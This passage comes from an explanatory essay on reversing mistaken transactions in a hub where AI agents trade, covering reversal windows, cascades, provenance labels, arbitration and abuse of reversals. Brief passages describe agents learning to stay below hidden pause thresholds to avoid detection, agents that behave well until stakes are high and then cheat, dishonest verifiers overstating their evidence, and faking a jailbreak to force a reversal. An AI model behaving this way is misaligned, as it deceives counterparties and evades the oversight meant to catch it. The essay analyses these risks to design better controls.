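| 15 minutes | Finality, every time | 1 | 0 | 160 minutes |
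| 15 minutes | Finality, but only before acting outside the hub | 2,047 | 0 | 10 minutes |

Even a one-minute wait prevents most of an error's spread. But if the reversal window is shorter than the time it takes to detect the error, the earliest transactions become final before anyone notices. A fifteen-minute window avoids this, but transactions without errors then take sixteen times as long. In de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's programming example, the appeal period is 24 hours, so a chain of ten such jobs would include ten days of waiting.

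The last row describes a compromise. Agents deal freely with each other inside the hub but wait before doing anything the hub can't reverse, as a cash machine's software confirms its records before paying out. The delay comes only once, at the end. But the hub may have to cancel thousands of transactions, and nobody can be sure what they own until the window for reversals closes. The arrangement also doesn't suit people who need the result immediately, such as a traveller who wants a room tonight.

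The RAILS hub scores each deal for risk, using the amount of money, the agent's record and four other factors, and makes riskier deals wait. Low-risk deals settle instantly, because agents work too fast for the hub to run slow checks on every deal. But none of the six factors directly counts how many other deals rely on the one being scored. If the 2,047 transactions were worth $40 each, the hub might settle every one instantly, although together they would be worth almost $82,000. To stop cascades, a hub would need to check for bursts of related deals as well as large ones.

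### Knowing which deals to cancel

During those ten minutes the hub might handle 100,000 sound transactions alongside the 2,047 that came from the error. To cancel only those 2,047, it needs a record of which transactions led to which.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a "logging hub" that records all communications in which agents negotiate and divide up work. After a violation, officials or software can trace what happened and penalise the agents responsible. Such a record would also help with reversals, but it would contain much confidential business information.

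RAILS records less, but its hub could follow a chain of delegated work because an agent signs a new contract with each agent it hires. In one example, a logistics agent hires a broker's agent, which hires a carrier's agent, which agrees to fees above the original limit. The hub's records would show who hired whom, although de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan leave open how to divide the blame. But when a hotel's agent orders extra food because of a booking, this kind of record wouldn't link the order to the booking, because nobody has delegated anything.

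In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend labelling every instruction and piece of data with its origin and passing the label from agent to agent. They propose this as a way to find the source of an attack, but the labels could also show which deals followed from a mistake.

A label shows that an agent read something, but not whether the agent relied on it. Suppose the hotel's agent reads the mistaken booking and then places 50 orders, only one of them for the extra food. All 50 might carry the label, and cancelling them all would undo 49 sound orders. The agent could instead declare what each order relied on, but it might be wrong or leave something out. The hub could use labels to find orders that might be affected, freeze them, and ask their owners before cancelling anything.

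The hub also needs authority over everyone involved. A company already has this authority over its own agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists rollback among six ways for a company to intervene, along with measures such as pausing an agent or asking a person. Several companies can give a hub similar authority by agreeing to its rules. Reid and colleagues point out that the open internet may have no central authority.

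### What counts as an error without a market price?

A stock exchange can compare a trade with recent prices, but a hub for agents often has no such benchmark. RAILS instead compares the result with the contract signed beforehand. This works well for specific terms, such as a charger's wattage, but not for vague requests such as "find a nice hotel".

The contract may also be wrong. If the agent misunderstands the user and writes 65 watts into the contract, the hub will approve the wrong charger. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan say this falls outside their guarantee. Asking the user to confirm the contract would catch some of these mistakes, if the user reads it.

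Sometimes the two sides understand the same word differently. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. If a buyer's agent means delivery by Friday and a seller's agent means dispatch by Friday, each has followed its instructions. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree on definitions in advance and specify how to settle disputes.

The other side also can't see an agent's private instructions, so it has no warning when the agent gets them wrong. Someone who buys a $40 share for a cent should suspect a mistake, but a shop that receives an order for 65 watts can't tell that the customer wanted 100.

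A fair rule would reverse a deal at the seller's expense only if the seller could have recognised the error when it accepted the order. The agent could send the relevant requirement with the order, so the seller's software could detect a mismatch before shipping. An order for 500 hotel rooms from a customer who usually books five should also make the seller ask whether the order is correct. The user, the agent's provider or an insurer would have to pay for errors the seller couldn't have recognised.

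### Who decides, and how quickly?

Reid and colleagues recommend cancellation periods and named arbitrators for high-value deals, but warn that these work "only at human speed". In the illustration, if a person takes five more minutes to decide, the number of transactions the hub has to handle rises from 2,047 to 65,535.

The hub could freeze a suspicious chain of transactions before judging it, as Sui's validators did with stolen money. Software could impose the freeze within seconds, and the hub could compensate the parties to any sound deals it held up.

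For limits on shared resources, Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds that trigger automatic pauses, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. On stock exchanges, however, hidden or flexible thresholds made honest traders nervous. A hub could hide what triggers a freeze but publish its rules for cancelling deals. Agents would then find it harder to avoid detection, and their users would know which deals could be cancelled.

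De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe their hub as neutral, but they leave open who would approve the verifiers and who could challenge a decision after the appeal period. Their company has an interest in how these questions are settled, because they plan to launch its reliability score before the hub and use the score to help decide which deals get closer checks. An exchange has a similar conflict of interest when it cancels trades after its own failure.

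A dishonest verifier can also claim to have used better evidence than it did. In de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's simulation, random audits always caught this eventually. Detection typically took about 547 rounds of audits when the hub checked 2% of decisions, and about 46 when it checked 40%. Audits can therefore remove a dishonest verifier over time, but they won't protect the first users it harms.

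### Agents that want a reversal

Chan and colleagues ask how people might abuse rollbacks but don't try to answer. One way is to falsely claim an error when a trade loses money. Suppose an agent buys 100 units at $50 each and can claim an error for a day afterwards, during which the price is equally likely to rise or fall by $5. If it rises, the agent keeps the units and gains $500. If it falls, the agent reverses the purchase and loses nothing. The agent gains $250 on average at the seller's expense, and sellers would raise their prices for everyone to cover such losses.

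A $500 fee for each reversal would make the trick worthless, but someone whose agent had made a $5,000 mistake would still pay it. The right fee depends on how much prices usually move during the reversal window, so a longer window needs a higher fee.

People could also abuse the ability to reverse deals. If a hub reverses deals whenever one agent has jailbroken the other, the owner of an agent that got a bad deal has a reason to fake an attack on that agent. Or a business could have its agent reserve all of a rival's hotel rooms and cancel just before the deadline, when it is too late for the rival to find other guests.

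RAILS would keep a record of each agent's disputes and violations, and could require more collateral from agents with a bad history. But Reid and colleagues note that such records work only if an agent can't return under a new name. They also describe agents that behave well until the stakes are high and then cheat.

Recourse relies on challengers to expose false claims. Anyone who claims compensation posts a deposit, anyone else can challenge the claim by posting a deposit too, and the winner receives the loser's deposit. If deposits are $100 and checking the evidence costs $10, a challenge is profitable on average when the challenger is more than 55% sure that the claim is false. That threshold rises to 75% with $20 deposits, and with $10 deposits a challenge is never profitable.

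In a simulation by Bindschaedler and colleagues, uncompensated losses rose about fivefold when claimants inflated their claims and nobody challenged them. Shopping agents' mistakes will often be small, so a hub that settled them through such claims would have to pay somebody to check the claims.
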